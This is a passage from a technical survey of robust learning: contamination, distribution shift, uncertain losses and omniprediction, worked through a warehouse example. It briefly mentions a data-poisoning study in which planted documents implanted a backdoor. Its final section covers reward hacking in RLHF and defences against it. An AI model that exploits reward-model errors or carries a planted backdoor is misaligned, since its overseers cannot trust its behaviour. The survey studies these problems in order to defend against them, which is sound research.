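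But min-min drops a record even when all three are correct. In that case it discards either the 3-hour or the 5-hour delivery, since dropping either one gives an equally good fit, and returns a slope of 1.6 or 2.4. Its training loss is 0.10, but its average loss over all three deliveries is 1.15 with either slope, compared with 0.67 for ERM.

Min-min is also harder to compute, because the designer must choose the records and the model together, and the problem is typically not convex. There are about 75 million ways to drop 5 records out of 100. One advantage of min-min is that, with a suitable set of weights, its estimate of a centre is the sample median. Blanchet and colleagues also describe min-min as provably optimal, up to constants, for estimating a mean when the clean distribution has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's and $\mathcal R$ contains only distributions whose mean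 hardly moves when a small fraction of the mass is removed. They leave open whether it is optimal more widely, for instance when the contamination shifts every record slightly.

### An objection to optimism

Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024), in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, call the optimistic (min-min) objective "antithetical to a robust formulation". A robust counterpart bounds the loss from above for every member of its set, and min-min does not. The argument for min-min is that it resembles procedures statisticians already trust, such as the median, not that it has a guarantee derived from first principles.

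Chan and colleagues find that the usual worst-case approach is no better. If a share $\alpha$ of the mass may have come from anywhere, the set includes distributions that put that share on the most harmful point possible. If the loss is unbounded, the worst-case loss is then infinite for any $\alpha > 0$.

They argue that both problems arise because the designer has assumed nothing about the clean distribution, and so cannot tell an outlier from an unusual but genuine record. Adding such an assumption lets the designer keep the worst-case approach while removing from the set every distribution that the clean data could not have come from.

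In the warehouse example, suppose the designer knows that no delivery takes more than 4 hours per tonne. The record of 14 hours for 2 tonnes must then be wrong. If at most one record is wrong and its load is right, the true time was between 0 and 8 hours. Minimising the worst total squared error over that range gives a slope of 2, the same as the correct records give. The exact match is a coincidence, because a slope of 2 predicts 4 hours for this load, which happens to be the middle of the range. However, the typing error no longer affects the slope, and the objective is still pessimistic.

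Chan and colleagues prove a more general result for distributions with a known log-concave shape, such as the normal, and an unknown centre. When the pessimistic set is restricted to that family, it is never wider than a confidence interval built on Huber's estimator. This is a convincing reply as long as the family contains the true distribution. If a jammed door really can make a delivery last 14 hours, the restricted set excludes the true distribution and its guarantee no longer holds.

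### How much contamination a learner can survive

No objective can cope with unlimited contamination. Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved a limit for yes-or-no classification, and Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives a short version of the proof. In their model, called malicious noise, an adversary gets to replace each training example with probability $\eta$ and may change both its features and its label. A learner can guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$ for every distribution of the data only if

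$$\eta<\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

The proof needs two inputs, $u$ and $v$, and two rules that agree on $u$ but not on $v$. Let $\varepsilon$ be 10%, and let $u$ make up 90% of the data and $v$ 10%, so that a model that gets $v$ wrong has an error of 10%. The limit is then $\eta=1/11$. Among 1,100 training examples, about 1,000 are genuine, of which 900 show $u$ and 100 show $v$ with the right label. The adversary uses the remaining 100 to show $v$ with the wrong label. The learner sees $v$ equally often with each label and would see the same data if the other rule were true, so more data cannot help it tell which rule is true.

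For an error below 5%, the contaminated share must stay under 4.76%, and for an error below 1% it must stay under 0.99%. If the contaminated share is 20%, no learner can guarantee an error below 25%.

If the class is finite and contains a perfect rule, ERM can get arbitrarily close to this limit given enough data. The perfect rule disagrees only with replaced examples, a share $\eta$ of the total, and ERM's choice disagrees with no more than that. Even if all its disagreements are with genuine examples, it is wrong on at most $\eta/(1-\eta)$ of those, which is exactly the limit. However, *Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* shows that the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to $\varepsilon/\Delta^2$, up to logarithmic factors, where $\Delta$ is the distance between $\eta$ and the limit. For a target error of $\varepsilon = 10\%$, going from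 8% contamination to 9% multiplies $\varepsilon/\Delta^2$ by 144.

The limit is so strict because the adversary controls the features. Diochnos shows that if the adversary can change only the labels of randomly selected examples, learning is possible at any rate below one half, again assuming that the class contains a perfect rule. In the two-input example, such an adversary could not turn a $u$ into a $v$ and could change only a minority of the labels on $v$.

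The limit applies to average error on clean data, so it doesn't conflict with the poisoning study. In that study, a tiny share of planted documents created a backdoor that ordinary inputs never triggered.

### Separate treatment for contamination and shift

A designer may face both problems, with wrong records in the training data and a different mix of lorries next year. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, treat them as successive steps:

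$$P_0\ \xrightarrow{\text{contamination}}\ \tilde P\ \xrightarrow{\text{sampling}}\ \hat P\ \xrightarrow{\text{shift}}\ Q.$$

Here $P_0$ is the clean source and $Q$ the distribution in use. From here on, $\varepsilon$ is the share of contaminated records and $\rho$ is the Wasserstein radius. The adversary may inspect the whole clean sample before replacing a share $\varepsilon$ of it with anything at all. The objective is

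$$\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\ \sup_{W_1(Q,P_0)\le\rho}\ R(h;Q).$$

The ball surrounds the clean source, although the designer has only the contaminated sample.

Li and colleagues propose two sanity checks for any method of this type. It should reduce to ordinary learning from contaminated data when there is no shift ($\rho=0$), and to ordinary DRO when there is no contamination ($\varepsilon=0$). Their formulation passes both checks, and they argue that several earlier formulations fail at least one.

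For a linear rule and a convex loss that changes by at most $\zeta$ per unit of prediction, the inner supremum again becomes the average loss under $P_0$ plus a penalty, $\rho\,\zeta\,\|w\|_*$. The penalty accounts for the shift exactly and doesn't involve the data, so the remaining problem is to minimise an average over clean data using a contaminated sample.

A robust loss is not enough for this. With absolute error, typing 14 hours instead of 5 leaves the warehouse slope at 2. But if the clerk types the last load as 20 tonnes instead of 2, the slope falls to 0.25, and the rule predicts half an hour for a 2-tonne delivery. Each record pulls on the slope in proportion to its load, so just above slope 2, the average loss rises by 0.33 hours per unit of slope with the correct records and by 7.67 once the load is mistyped. Li and colleagues therefore need a way to average these pulls without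 letting a few extreme ones dominate.

### Robust mean estimation

A small share of points can move a mean a long way only by lying far from the rest, and that creates a large variance in some direction. The algorithm that Li and colleagues use looks for this variance:

1. Give every point equal weight.
2. Compute the weighted mean and the direction in which the points vary most.
3. Score each point by its squared distance from the mean along that direction.
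4. Take the highest-scoring points that hold at least a share $\varepsilon$ of the weight. Reduce their weights in proportion to their scores, so that the top one falls to zero.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the remaining weight is below $1-2\varepsilon$, then return the last mean computed.

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 10% and there are ten readings, of which three are $-1$, three are 0, three are 1 and one is 50. The first mean is 5. The reading of 50 has a score of 2,025 and no other reading has a score above 36, so the algorithm removes the 50, and the mean of the rest is 0.

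The median would do just as well here. But with $d$ features, the squared error of taking a separate median for each feature grows in proportion to $d$. Tukey's median, a version that considers all directions at once, avoids this but is NP-hard to compute in high dimensions. Filtering runs in polynomial time, and its error does not grow with $d$.

If the clean points have variance at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the error is of order $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$, and no method can improve on this order without further assumptions. For example, a source that always gives 0 and one that gives 10 in 1% of cases and 0 otherwise both have variance below 1, but their means are 0 and 0.1. An adversary who controls 1% of the data can make either source look like the other, so any estimate is off by at least 0.05 for one of them, which is half of $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$ when $\sigma = 1$ and $\varepsilon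 = 0.01$. In classification the corresponding limit is of order $\varepsilon$, because one example can add at most one mistake, whereas a rare reading can be very far from the others.

### The algorithm and its guarantee

Training needs many averages, and each depends on the current model. Li and colleagues rewrite the loss so that every one of them is a mean that the filter can handle. For absolute error,

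$$|w\cdot x_i-y_i|=\max_{|\alpha_i|\le1}\ \alpha_i\,(w\cdot x_i-y_i).$$

The best $\alpha_i$ is 1 when the prediction is too high and $-1$ when it is too low. With the $\alpha_i$ held fixed, the weights $w$ meet the features only through the average of $\alpha_ix_i$. The algorithm is primal-dual, which means that it alternates between improving $w$ and improving the $\alpha_i$:

1. Estimate the average of $\alpha_ix_i$ with the filter, using values of $\alpha_i$ extrapolated from the last two rounds.
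2. Move $w$ a limited distance to lower the sum of the estimated loss and the penalty.
3. Update each $\alpha_i$ from its own record, contaminated or not.

The third step can safely use raw records because a bad record affects only its own $\alpha_i$, which is at most 1 in absolute value. The filter then deals with that record again in the next round. The proof shows that the run on contaminated data produces the same sequence of models as a run on clean data with slightly inaccurate averages.

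With high probability, the final weights $\hat w$ satisfy

$$\sup_Q R(h_{\hat w};Q)\ \le\ \min_w\sup_Q R(h_w;Q)+O\big(\sigma\,\zeta\,\sqrt\varepsilon\,\|w^*\|_2\big),$$

where both suprema cover the ball around $P_0$ and $w^*$ is the best choice of weights. The sample must be roughly proportional to $d/\varepsilon$, with a further factor for how large the weights may be. Quadrupling the contamination doubles the error term, and the radius does not enter that term at all. Li and colleagues present this as the first rigorous guarantee for both problems that comes with an efficient algorithm.

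The assumptions are restrictive. The predictor must be linear, which excludes neural networks, and the loss must be convex with bounded slope, which excludes squared error. The clean features must have bounded variance, although the labels need no assumption. The designer must supply $\varepsilon$ and $\sigma$. The result also leaves a constant unspecified, so the warehouse can't use it to calculate how many hours of extra error to expect from 1% contamination. The filter may reduce the weight of a small group of genuine lorries with very unusual loads, just as it does with typing errors.

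### Methods that put both problems in one ball

Earlier methods mostly widened the ambiguity set around the contaminated data until it covered both the contamination and the shift. Plain Wasserstein DRO can do this, but the radius may have to be much larger than the expected shift. If 1% of the records lie 100 units from where they should be, moving them back adds 1 unit of distance, so the radius may have to be about 1 even when the expected shift is only 0.1. *Distributionally Robust K-Means Clustering* (2026) takes this approach, using a ball around the contaminated sample that contains the clean distribution with high probability.

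In 2023 Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee proposed a distance that ignores a share $\varepsilon$ of the mass and measures the Wasserstein distance for the rest. If the designer sets $\varepsilon$ and the radius correctly, a ball in this distance contains the distribution in use, so the worst-case loss over the ball is an upper limit on the loss in use. Li and colleagues object that the ball also contains distributions that keep the outliers and ignore good records. As the radius shrinks to zero, the objective approaches a variant of conditional value at risk, the average over a fixed share of the largest losses. For the four losses 1, 2, 3 and 10 with $\varepsilon=1/4$, this is the average of the largest three, which is 5. It includes the outlier and leaves out the best-fitted record, so the method fails the check for zero shift. Li and colleagues consider the method better suited to outliers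 that appear in use, and add that its error bound gets worse as the number of features grows.

DORO, which Zhai and colleagues introduced in 2021, is nearer to a combination of min-min and min-max. It removes a share $\varepsilon$ of the training data, chosen so that the worst-case reweighting of the rest gives the smallest possible average loss. From the losses 1, 2, 3 and 10, it would drop the 10. If no remaining record may have a weight above 1/2, the worst average of the other three is 2.5. Removing data before reweighting makes sense, but Li and colleagues point out that the proposed algorithm is not guaranteed to find the minimum. DORO's theory also rests on unusual assumptions and does not recover the standard results for contaminated data when there is no shift.

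Another option is unbalanced transport, which lets a distribution drop or add mass, with a penalty, instead of moving it. *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Outlier Resilience* (2025) uses it so that distant outliers no longer force a large radius. In 2024, Wang and colleagues reported better results with a similar method than with plain Wasserstein DRO or the 2023 distance, but they gave no bound on the estimation error.

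Most of these criticisms come from work that proposes a competing method, but an independent experiment supports the criticism of plain Wasserstein DRO. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* (2026) tested regression with 20% of the training pairs corrupted. Plain Wasserstein DRO barely improved with more data, because its ball stayed centred on the contaminated sample. The paper's method, which replaces transport with another measure of distance, was more stable than the outlier-aware Wasserstein methods when there were many features or when the outliers were only moderately extreme.

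### Work from 2026

*Wasserstein Filtering* (2026) presents a method for estimating the whole clean distribution, not just its mean, after an adversary has modified a share of the sample. The method could be combined with any Wasserstein DRO solver. If the estimated distribution is within $\tau$ of the clean source, then by the triangle inequality a ball of radius $\tau+\rho$ around the estimate contains every shifted distribution within $\rho$ of the source. This would let the designer handle contamination and shift separately without requiring a linear model, but the designer would need a reliable value for $\tau$, and the filter's theory requires its own structural conditions.

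*Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) deals with outliers that appear only once the model is in use. It builds contamination sets that remain workable when the data have no upper limit, where Chan and colleagues found an infinite worst case.

The closest successor to the two-step problem is *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026), which concerns models that predict the time until an event. Its training data follow Huber's contamination model, and the population the model is used on is a mixture of groups whose proportions may differ from those in training. The groups are unlabelled, which makes the problem harder than the one Li and colleagues solve, because a rare group that the model predicts badly and a batch of corrupted records both produce a few large losses. The designer can't tell from the losses alone which records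 to protect and which to discard, so it is worth checking some by hand before choosing an objective.

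## Specifying the uncertainty set for the loss

The methods for contamination and shift take the loss as given, so the designer must know before training how bad each kind of error is, but often nobody knows this. Suppose the warehouse wants a classifier that warns staff when a lorry will unload late. A false alarm wastes a little time, while a missed delay holds up the next lorry. The manager can only say that a miss is between one and five times as bad as a false alarm.

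### Cost intervals

On the same test deliveries, classifier A raises 10 false alarms and misses 2 delays, and classifier B raises 3 false alarms and misses 6. If a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a miss has a loss of $c$, the total loss is $10+2c$ for A and $3+6c$ for B.

| Cost of a miss | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 9 |
| 1.75 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| 5 | 20 | 33 |

B is better if the loss from a miss is below 1.75, and A is better above that. The worst-case loss is 20 for A and 33 for B, so A is the solution to the robust counterpart.

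Every classifier's total loss rises with $c$, so the worst case is $c=5$. Robust training over this interval is the same as ERM with the loss for a miss set to 5, and the lower end of the interval has no effect. A manager who raises the upper end to be safe is changing the loss that ERM minimizes.

The answer also depends on which cost the designer holds fixed. Suppose a miss costs 1 and a false alarm costs between 0.2 and 1. The ratio still runs from 1 to 5, and the same classifier is better at each ratio as before. But the worst totals are now 12 for A and 9 for B, so the robust choice is B. The minimax-regret choice also switches from A to B, because the worst regrets are 3 for A and 13 for B in the first version, and 3 and 2.6 in the second. The designer should fix whichever cost they can state in hours or money and let the other vary.

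As with the typing error, the uncertainty sets for the data and the loss can overlap. For example, multiplying the loss for failing to predict a late lorry by 5 changes the objective in the same way as counting each late lorry in the records five times.

### Several losses and their mixtures

Sometimes the designer is unsure about the whole form of the loss. Let $L_1,\dots,L_p$ be the candidates and $R_k(h)$ the average of $L_k$ for model $h$. A mixture gives the losses weights $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_p$ that are non-negative and add up to 1. Allowing every mixture makes the worst case no worse, because

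$$\max_\lambda\ \sum_{k=1}^p\lambda_kR_k(h)=\max_k R_k(h).$$

A weighted average of losses cannot exceed the largest loss, and it equals the largest loss when that loss has all the weight. If the designer allows only some mixtures, such as those that give each loss at least 10% of the weight, the maximum is at a corner of the allowed set because the average is linear in the weights.

Mixtures still matter for finding the model. In the unloading-time example, suppose the designer doesn't know whether underestimates or overestimates should count triple. On the three correct records, the best slope is 2.5 if underestimates count triple and 1.5 if overestimates do, with an average loss of 0.83 either way. The robust choice is a slope of 2, where both average losses are 1.33. ERM with either loss alone doesn't give that slope, but ERM with an equal mixture of the two does, because the mixture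 is proportional to the absolute error.

Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2020) developed this approach for machine learning in *Agnostic Learning with Multiple Objectives*. They object to the usual equal-weight average of the losses because a good average can hide a large deterioration in one of them. They instead minimize the worst mixture of the losses over a set $\Lambda$ that the designer chooses. If the solution is unique, it is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other model is at least as good on every loss and better on one.

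They also bound how far the worst loss on new data can exceed the worst loss in training. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ in the class satisfies

$$\max_{\lambda\in\Lambda}R_\lambda(h)\ \le\ \max_{\lambda\in\Lambda}\hat R_\lambda(h)+2\beta\,\mathfrak R(\mathcal H)+M\epsilon+\beta D\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Lambda_\epsilon|/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Here $R_\lambda$ is the average loss under mixture $\lambda$, and the hat marks its value on the $m$ training records. $\mathfrak R(\mathcal H)$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit random noise. $\beta$ bounds the weighted average of the losses' Lipschitz constants, $M$ bounds the losses themselves, and $D$ bounds the distance between any two prediction-label pairs. $|\Lambda_\epsilon|$ is the number of mixtures needed so that every member of $\Lambda$ is within $\epsilon$ of at least one of them.

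When $\Lambda$ contains all mixtures of the $p$ losses, the worst mixture is a single loss, so a bound for each loss is enough, and $\log(p/\delta)$ replaces $\log(|\Lambda_\epsilon|/\delta)$. At 95% confidence, going from one loss to six increases the last term by only 26%. Learning with several losses therefore takes little more data than learning with one, although the model may have to do worse on each of them.

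The training algorithm works like the one for group DRO, except that it weights losses instead of groups. It returns the average of the model's parameters over all rounds. Cortes and colleagues prove that this converges when the losses are convex in the parameters.

They compared it with equal weights on two sets of small images and on Adult, a dataset of census records, using both logistic regression and a neural network. For logistic regression on Adult, the hinge loss fell from 0.967 to 0.518 and the cross-entropy from 0.680 to 0.501, but the 1-norm loss rose from 0.250 to 0.871. The largest of the four reported losses therefore fell only from 0.967 to 0.871. The largest reported loss on test data fell in four of the six comparisons and rose in two. In all six, the models ranked positive cases above negative ones more reliably, although the algorithm had not trained for that. This is moderate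 evidence for the method, and the Adult result shows how much one loss can rise when another starts out larger.

The comparison also depends on the scale of each loss, just as the choice between A and B depended on the unit. Cortes and colleagues rescale the losses to have Lipschitz constants of at most 1. This limits how steep each loss can be, but it doesn't make a hinge loss of 0.5 as harmful as a cross-entropy loss of 0.5.

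### Building the set from stated choices

People often find it easier to choose between two outcomes than to give a number for each. If the warehouse staff would rather have two false alarms than one missed delay, then $c$ is at least 2. A is better at every remaining value of $c$, so this one answer is enough to choose between the two classifiers.

Preference-robust optimisation extends this idea to utility functions, which score outcomes so that higher is better. It collects the utilities that fit the decision-maker's stated choices in a set $\mathcal U$, and picks the decision $x$ that does best under the least favourable of them:

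$$\max_x\ \min_{u\in\mathcal U}\ \mathbb E\,[u(\text{outcome of }x)].$$

Wu and Xu (2022), in *Preference Robust Modified Optimized Certainty Equivalent*, describe uncertainty about the utility function as uncertainty about taste. DRO instead addresses uncertainty about belief, meaning the probabilities of the outcomes. Wu and Xu credit Armbruster and Delage with a comprehensive treatment, in which the uncertainty set contains the utility functions consistent with a person's choices between lotteries and with general traits such as risk aversion.

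Suppose no delay has a loss of 0, a four-hour delay has a loss of 1, and the loss $v$ of a two-hour delay is unknown. A dispatcher prefers a certain two-hour delay to a coin toss between no delay and a four-hour delay, so $v\le0.5$. The dispatcher also prefers a one-in-four chance of a four-hour delay to a certain two-hour delay, so $v\ge0.25$. One schedule always runs two hours late, and another runs four hours late on 40% of days and is otherwise on time. The first has a daily loss between 0.25 and 0.5, and the second has an average daily loss of 0.4. The second schedule is the robust choice because its worst-case average loss is lower, even though the first has a lower loss whenever $v<0.4$, which is more than half of the interval.

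Fixing the costs of two outcomes at 0 and 1 was necessary because stated choices determine a utility only up to its zero point and unit. For example, $u$ and $100u$ represent the same preferences, and if both were in the set, the worst case would depend on an arbitrary factor of 100.

Wu and Xu instead assume that the decision-maker has a nominal utility but isn't sure it is right, so they take a Wasserstein ball around it. An increasing utility that runs from 0 to 1 has the same form as a cumulative distribution function, so a distance between distributions can measure the gap between two utilities. If the utilities are piecewise linear and there are finitely many outcomes, finding the worst utility is a linear programme. Their algorithm alternates between solving that programme and improving the decision.

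The quality of the set depends on the answers used to build it. Wu and Xu mention cognitive difficulty, incomplete information and disagreement among stakeholders as sources of ambiguity. If two managers have opposite preferences, there may be no utility that fits all the answers. The designer then has to include both managers' utilities in the set or ask someone to decide between them.

### Postponing the choice of loss

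In worst-case training, the designer chooses one decision rule before the loss is known. If the loss becomes known before each decision, the designer can instead train a model to forecast a probability, and the user can use the forecast and the loss to decide.

Let $p$ be the forecast probability that a lorry will be late. Raising the alarm has an expected cost of $1-p$, and staying silent has an expected cost of $cp$. The alarm is therefore worthwhile when

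$$p>\frac1{1+c}.$$

As the loss from a miss, $c$, rises from 1 to 5, the alarm threshold falls from 1/2 to 1/6. A forecast of 30% therefore triggers an alarm at $c=5$ but not at $c=1$, with no retraining.

This works only if the forecasts are calibrated, meaning that for each value $v$, a share $v$ of the cases with forecast $v$ turn out positive. Suppose lorries with a forecast of 10% are late 30% of the time. At $c=5$ the staff would stay silent, since 10% is below 1/6, at an average cost of 1.5 per lorry, when an alarm would have cost 0.7. But calibration alone is not enough. If 20% of all lorries are late, a forecast of 20% for every lorry is calibrated but doesn't help staff decide which ones to prepare for.

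An omnipredictor is a forecaster that comes with a guarantee for a whole family of losses. Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025), in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*, define it for yes-or-no labels. For a family $\mathcal L$ of losses and a comparator class $\mathcal H$, the forecaster $p$ must satisfy

$$\mathbb E\,[\ell(k_\ell(p(x)),y)]\ \le\ \min_{h\in\mathcal H}\mathbb E\,[\ell(h(x),y)]+\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every }\ell\in\mathcal L.$$

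The function $k_\ell$ converts a probability into the action with the smallest expected loss under $\ell$, as the threshold did for the alarm, and can be computed without data. The inequality bounds the regret of a single forecaster for every loss in the family, even though the comparator on the right may be a different rule for each loss.

The usual proof, due to Gopalan and colleagues in 2023, imagines a world where the labels $\tilde y$ come from the forecasts themselves, so that a lorry with a forecast of 30% is late with probability 30%. In that world the converted forecasts are the best possible decisions. Suppose that switching between $y$ and $\tilde y$ changes the expected loss of the converted forecasts by at most $\varepsilon$, and that the same is true for every comparator. Then

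$$\mathbb E\,[\ell(k_\ell(p),y)]\le\mathbb E\,[\ell(k_\ell(p),\tilde y)]+\varepsilon\le\mathbb E\,[\ell(h,\tilde y)]+\varepsilon\le\mathbb E\,[\ell(h,y)]+2\varepsilon.$$

Calibration ensures the first condition, and multiaccuracy ensures the second. Multiaccuracy requires the forecast errors to be uncorrelated with certain functions of the features, which here are built from the losses and the comparators.

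### What an omnipredictor costs to learn

The true probability of a positive label, given the features, is an omnipredictor for every loss and every comparator class, but it is usually too hard to estimate accurately. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (Gibbs and Tibshirani, 2025) shows that competing with every possible rule is essentially as hard as estimating that probability everywhere. With ten features, halving the average error of the estimate can take about 4,096 times as much data, even if the probability changes smoothly. The designer therefore has to limit the comparator class. If it contains only linear rules, the guarantee is only that no linear rule would have done much better.

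For a limited class, the amount of data needed has fallen quickly. Under the bound that Gopalan and colleagues obtained in 2023, halving $\varepsilon$ took about 1,000 times as much data. Okoroafor and colleagues reduced this to about four times, the same as for training on a single loss, for a family that includes all bounded convex losses. They did so by replacing full calibration with a weaker condition that still suffices for the proof. Gibbs and Tibshirani prove that methods requiring both full calibration and multiaccuracy cannot match this rate, at least under the usual measure of calibration error.

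Okoroafor and colleagues' forecaster is randomised, so two lorries with identical features can receive different forecasts, which is awkward to audit and hard to explain to the people affected. Fixing each input's random draw in advance can break calibration when some inputs are very common. Suppose half of all lorries are of a type that is never late and the other half are of a type that is always late. A forecaster is perfectly calibrated if it gives the punctual type a 1/3 chance of being late two times out of three and a 2/3 chance otherwise, and gives the late type 2/3 two times out of three and 1/3 otherwise. If each type must always receive the same one of those two forecasts, the calibration error is at least 1/6.

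Gibbs and Tibshirani avoided randomisation for proper losses, which a forecaster minimises by reporting the true probability. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) then avoided it without this restriction, using essentially the same amount of data as the randomised method. The algorithm first estimates a range for the true probability at each input. This range is narrow for inputs that appear often in the data, so little randomness remains at those inputs when the algorithm fixes the random draws.

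Omnipredictors can also be simple. A single-index model computes a weighted sum of the features and applies an increasing function to get a probability. Earlier work needed on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ such models for matching losses, a family that includes the squared and logistic losses. Bateni, Hadizadeh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* that if the data distribution is known, one such model is enough, with no excess error.

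However, an omnipredictor need not be calibrated. In *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction*, Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) construct one whose average forecast is at least 25 percentage points from the actual frequency. Its comparators cannot capture the pattern in the labels, so they are easy to beat. A designer who shows the probabilities to users should check calibration separately.

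### When to postpone the choice

Postponing the choice is better than worst-case training when users know their own costs by the time they act, especially when those costs differ between users. In the earlier example, the worst-case designer deploys A and incurs a loss of 12 if a miss turns out to cost 1, although B would have incurred a loss of 9. With a forecast, the staff can set the threshold to match the cost they face. If they never learn the cost, they can still use the threshold of 1/6, which protects against $c=5$.

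For numerical predictions, a single forecast may not be enough. Suppose half of all 2-tonne deliveries take 3 hours and half take 5. Under squared error, the best prediction is the mean, 4 hours. Under absolute error with underestimates weighted triple, the best prediction is 5 hours, which can't be worked out from the mean alone. Gibbs and Tibshirani extend their method to one chosen quantity, such as the mean or a particular quantile, and all the losses that are proper for it. A designer who expects losses that depend on different quantities has to forecast more of the distribution.

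The problem is also harder with more than two classes. *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (Hu, Tian and Yang, 2026) gives a method that needs a number of samples growing like $\varepsilon^{-(k+1)}$ for $k$ classes and error $\varepsilon$. With ten classes, halving the error multiplies the data required by about 2,000. Bateni and colleagues have since reduced the growth to $1/\varepsilon^2$ for any fixed number of classes, under a condition on the distribution of the features.

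These guarantees assume that the data seen in deployment come from the training distribution. If an adversary chooses the cases one by one, the family of losses must be smaller. Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026), in *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond*, prove that no forecaster can then compete with even two simple rules under every bounded proper loss. Over 1,200 forecasts, with losses between 0 and 1, the total regret can reach at least 100. Such losses may jump at any threshold, so once the sequence is known, there is always one that penalises the forecasts heavily and one of the rules only lightly. For smoother proper losses, such as squared and logarithmic loss, the total regret can grow as slowly as the cube root of the number of forecasts.

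Postponing also fails when the decision changes the outcome. If an alarm brings extra staff to the dock and the lorry then finishes on time, the records understate the risk for the lorries that received alarms. The designer would need a separate forecast for each action.

### Uncertainty about which input changes to forbid

The harsher loss behind separate sets counts an error if any allowed change to the input makes the classifier wrong. The designer must list the allowed changes but may not know the right list. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets* (Lechner, Pathak and Urner, 2023) assumes that the true perturbation type belongs to a known family, for example balls of unknown radius. The learner has to do nearly as well as the best rule in the class under the true type.

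The easiest case is a family in which the types are ordered from smaller to larger and some rule makes no errors under the true type. The learner looks for the largest type under which some rule fits the training data perfectly, because protection against a larger type also covers the smaller ones. Lechner and colleagues prove that such learning is possible for any class of finite VC dimension, a standard measure of complexity, although their bound on the amount of data needed grows exponentially with that dimension.

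When no rule is perfect, samples alone are not enough. Suppose 40% of cases have a reading of 0 and label 1, 40% have a reading of 2 and label 0, and 20% have a reading of 5 and label 1. The class contains rules that answer 1 up to some threshold and 0 above it. If an attacker can move a reading by 0.9, a threshold of 1 fails only on the last group, which is 20% of cases. Any rule that does as well must answer 1 at 0.9 and 0 at 1.1. If the attacker can instead move a reading by 1.5, every such rule fails on both of the large groups, while a threshold of 7 fails on only 40% of cases. More data cannot help, because the readings don't depend on what the attacker can do.

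One remedy is an attack oracle, which, given a model and an input, either finds an allowed change to the input that alters the model's answer or certifies that none exists. Lechner and colleagues show that a perfect oracle restores learnability for ordered families. Real attack programs, such as the search used in adversarial training, cannot certify that no such change exists.

The other remedy is to let the model abstain. Suppose half the cases have a reading of $-3$ and label 1, and half have a reading of 3 and label 0. The attacker can move the two kinds by different, unknown distances that add up to at most 6. If the distances are 5 and 1, the threshold must be at 2, and if they are 1 and 5, it must be at $-2$. No threshold works for both, and even a perfect oracle doesn't solve the problem in general. A model that answers only at $-3$ and below or at 3 and above, and abstains in between,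 is never wrong. However, someone has to deal with the abstentions, and abstaining on an unaltered input still counts as an error under the definition of the loss.

### Learned reward models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a language model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly, so the loss is itself an estimate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that optimising such an estimate is dangerous even if it is accurate on average, because training moves the language model towards answers whose reward the estimate exaggerates. Some of these answers may be rare or absent in the preference data. This is the optimizer's curse again, except that the optimisation also changes which answers the reward model has to score.

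A common defence is to train several reward models and combine their scores pessimistically. Developers have used the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one robust problem. Let $p$ be the distribution of plausible rewards for an answer. An adversary may replace it with $Q$, but pays a penalty $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

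$$\tilde r=\min_Q\big\{\mathbb E_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}=-\beta\log\mathbb E_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

The worst $Q$ multiplies the probability of each reward by a factor proportional to $e^{-r/\beta}$, which makes low rewards more likely. When $\beta$ is very large, the adversary can hardly change the distribution, so $\tilde r$ is close to the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $\tilde r$ approaches the minimum reward. If the rewards are normally distributed, $\tilde r$ is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$.

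Suppose ten reward models score an answer, with eight giving it 2 and two giving it $-2$. The mean is 1.2 and the variance is 2.56.

| $\beta$ | Exact robust reward | Mean minus variance$/2\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.2 | −1.68 | −5.20 |

A duller answer that all ten models score at 1 has a robust reward of 1 at every $\beta$. The divided answer has the higher robust reward at $\beta=10$, but the dull one does at $\beta=1$. At $\beta=0.2$ the variance formula gives the divided answer $-5.2$, which no reweighting of the ten scores could produce because it is lower than all of them. Hahami and colleagues still recommend this formula as a default for small ensembles, because they have too few scores to estimate the finer features of the distribution. With five models, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%.

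If all the reward models make the same mistake, no way of combining their scores helps. For example, if every model overrates long answers, their scores agree and the pessimistic score is as wrong as the mean. Hahami and colleagues cite earlier experiments that found such shared errors.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, build the set without an ensemble. They assume that the true reward has a known correlation $r$ with the learned one, the proxy, when both score the behaviour of a trusted reference policy. The set contains every reward with that correlation. Scale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. Any member of the set is then $r$ times the proxy plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times a part that is uncorrelated with it. Let $g$ be the new policy's average proxy reward, and let $\chi^2$ be the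 chi-squared divergence of its behaviour from the reference policy's. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the worst average true reward is

$$r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}.$$

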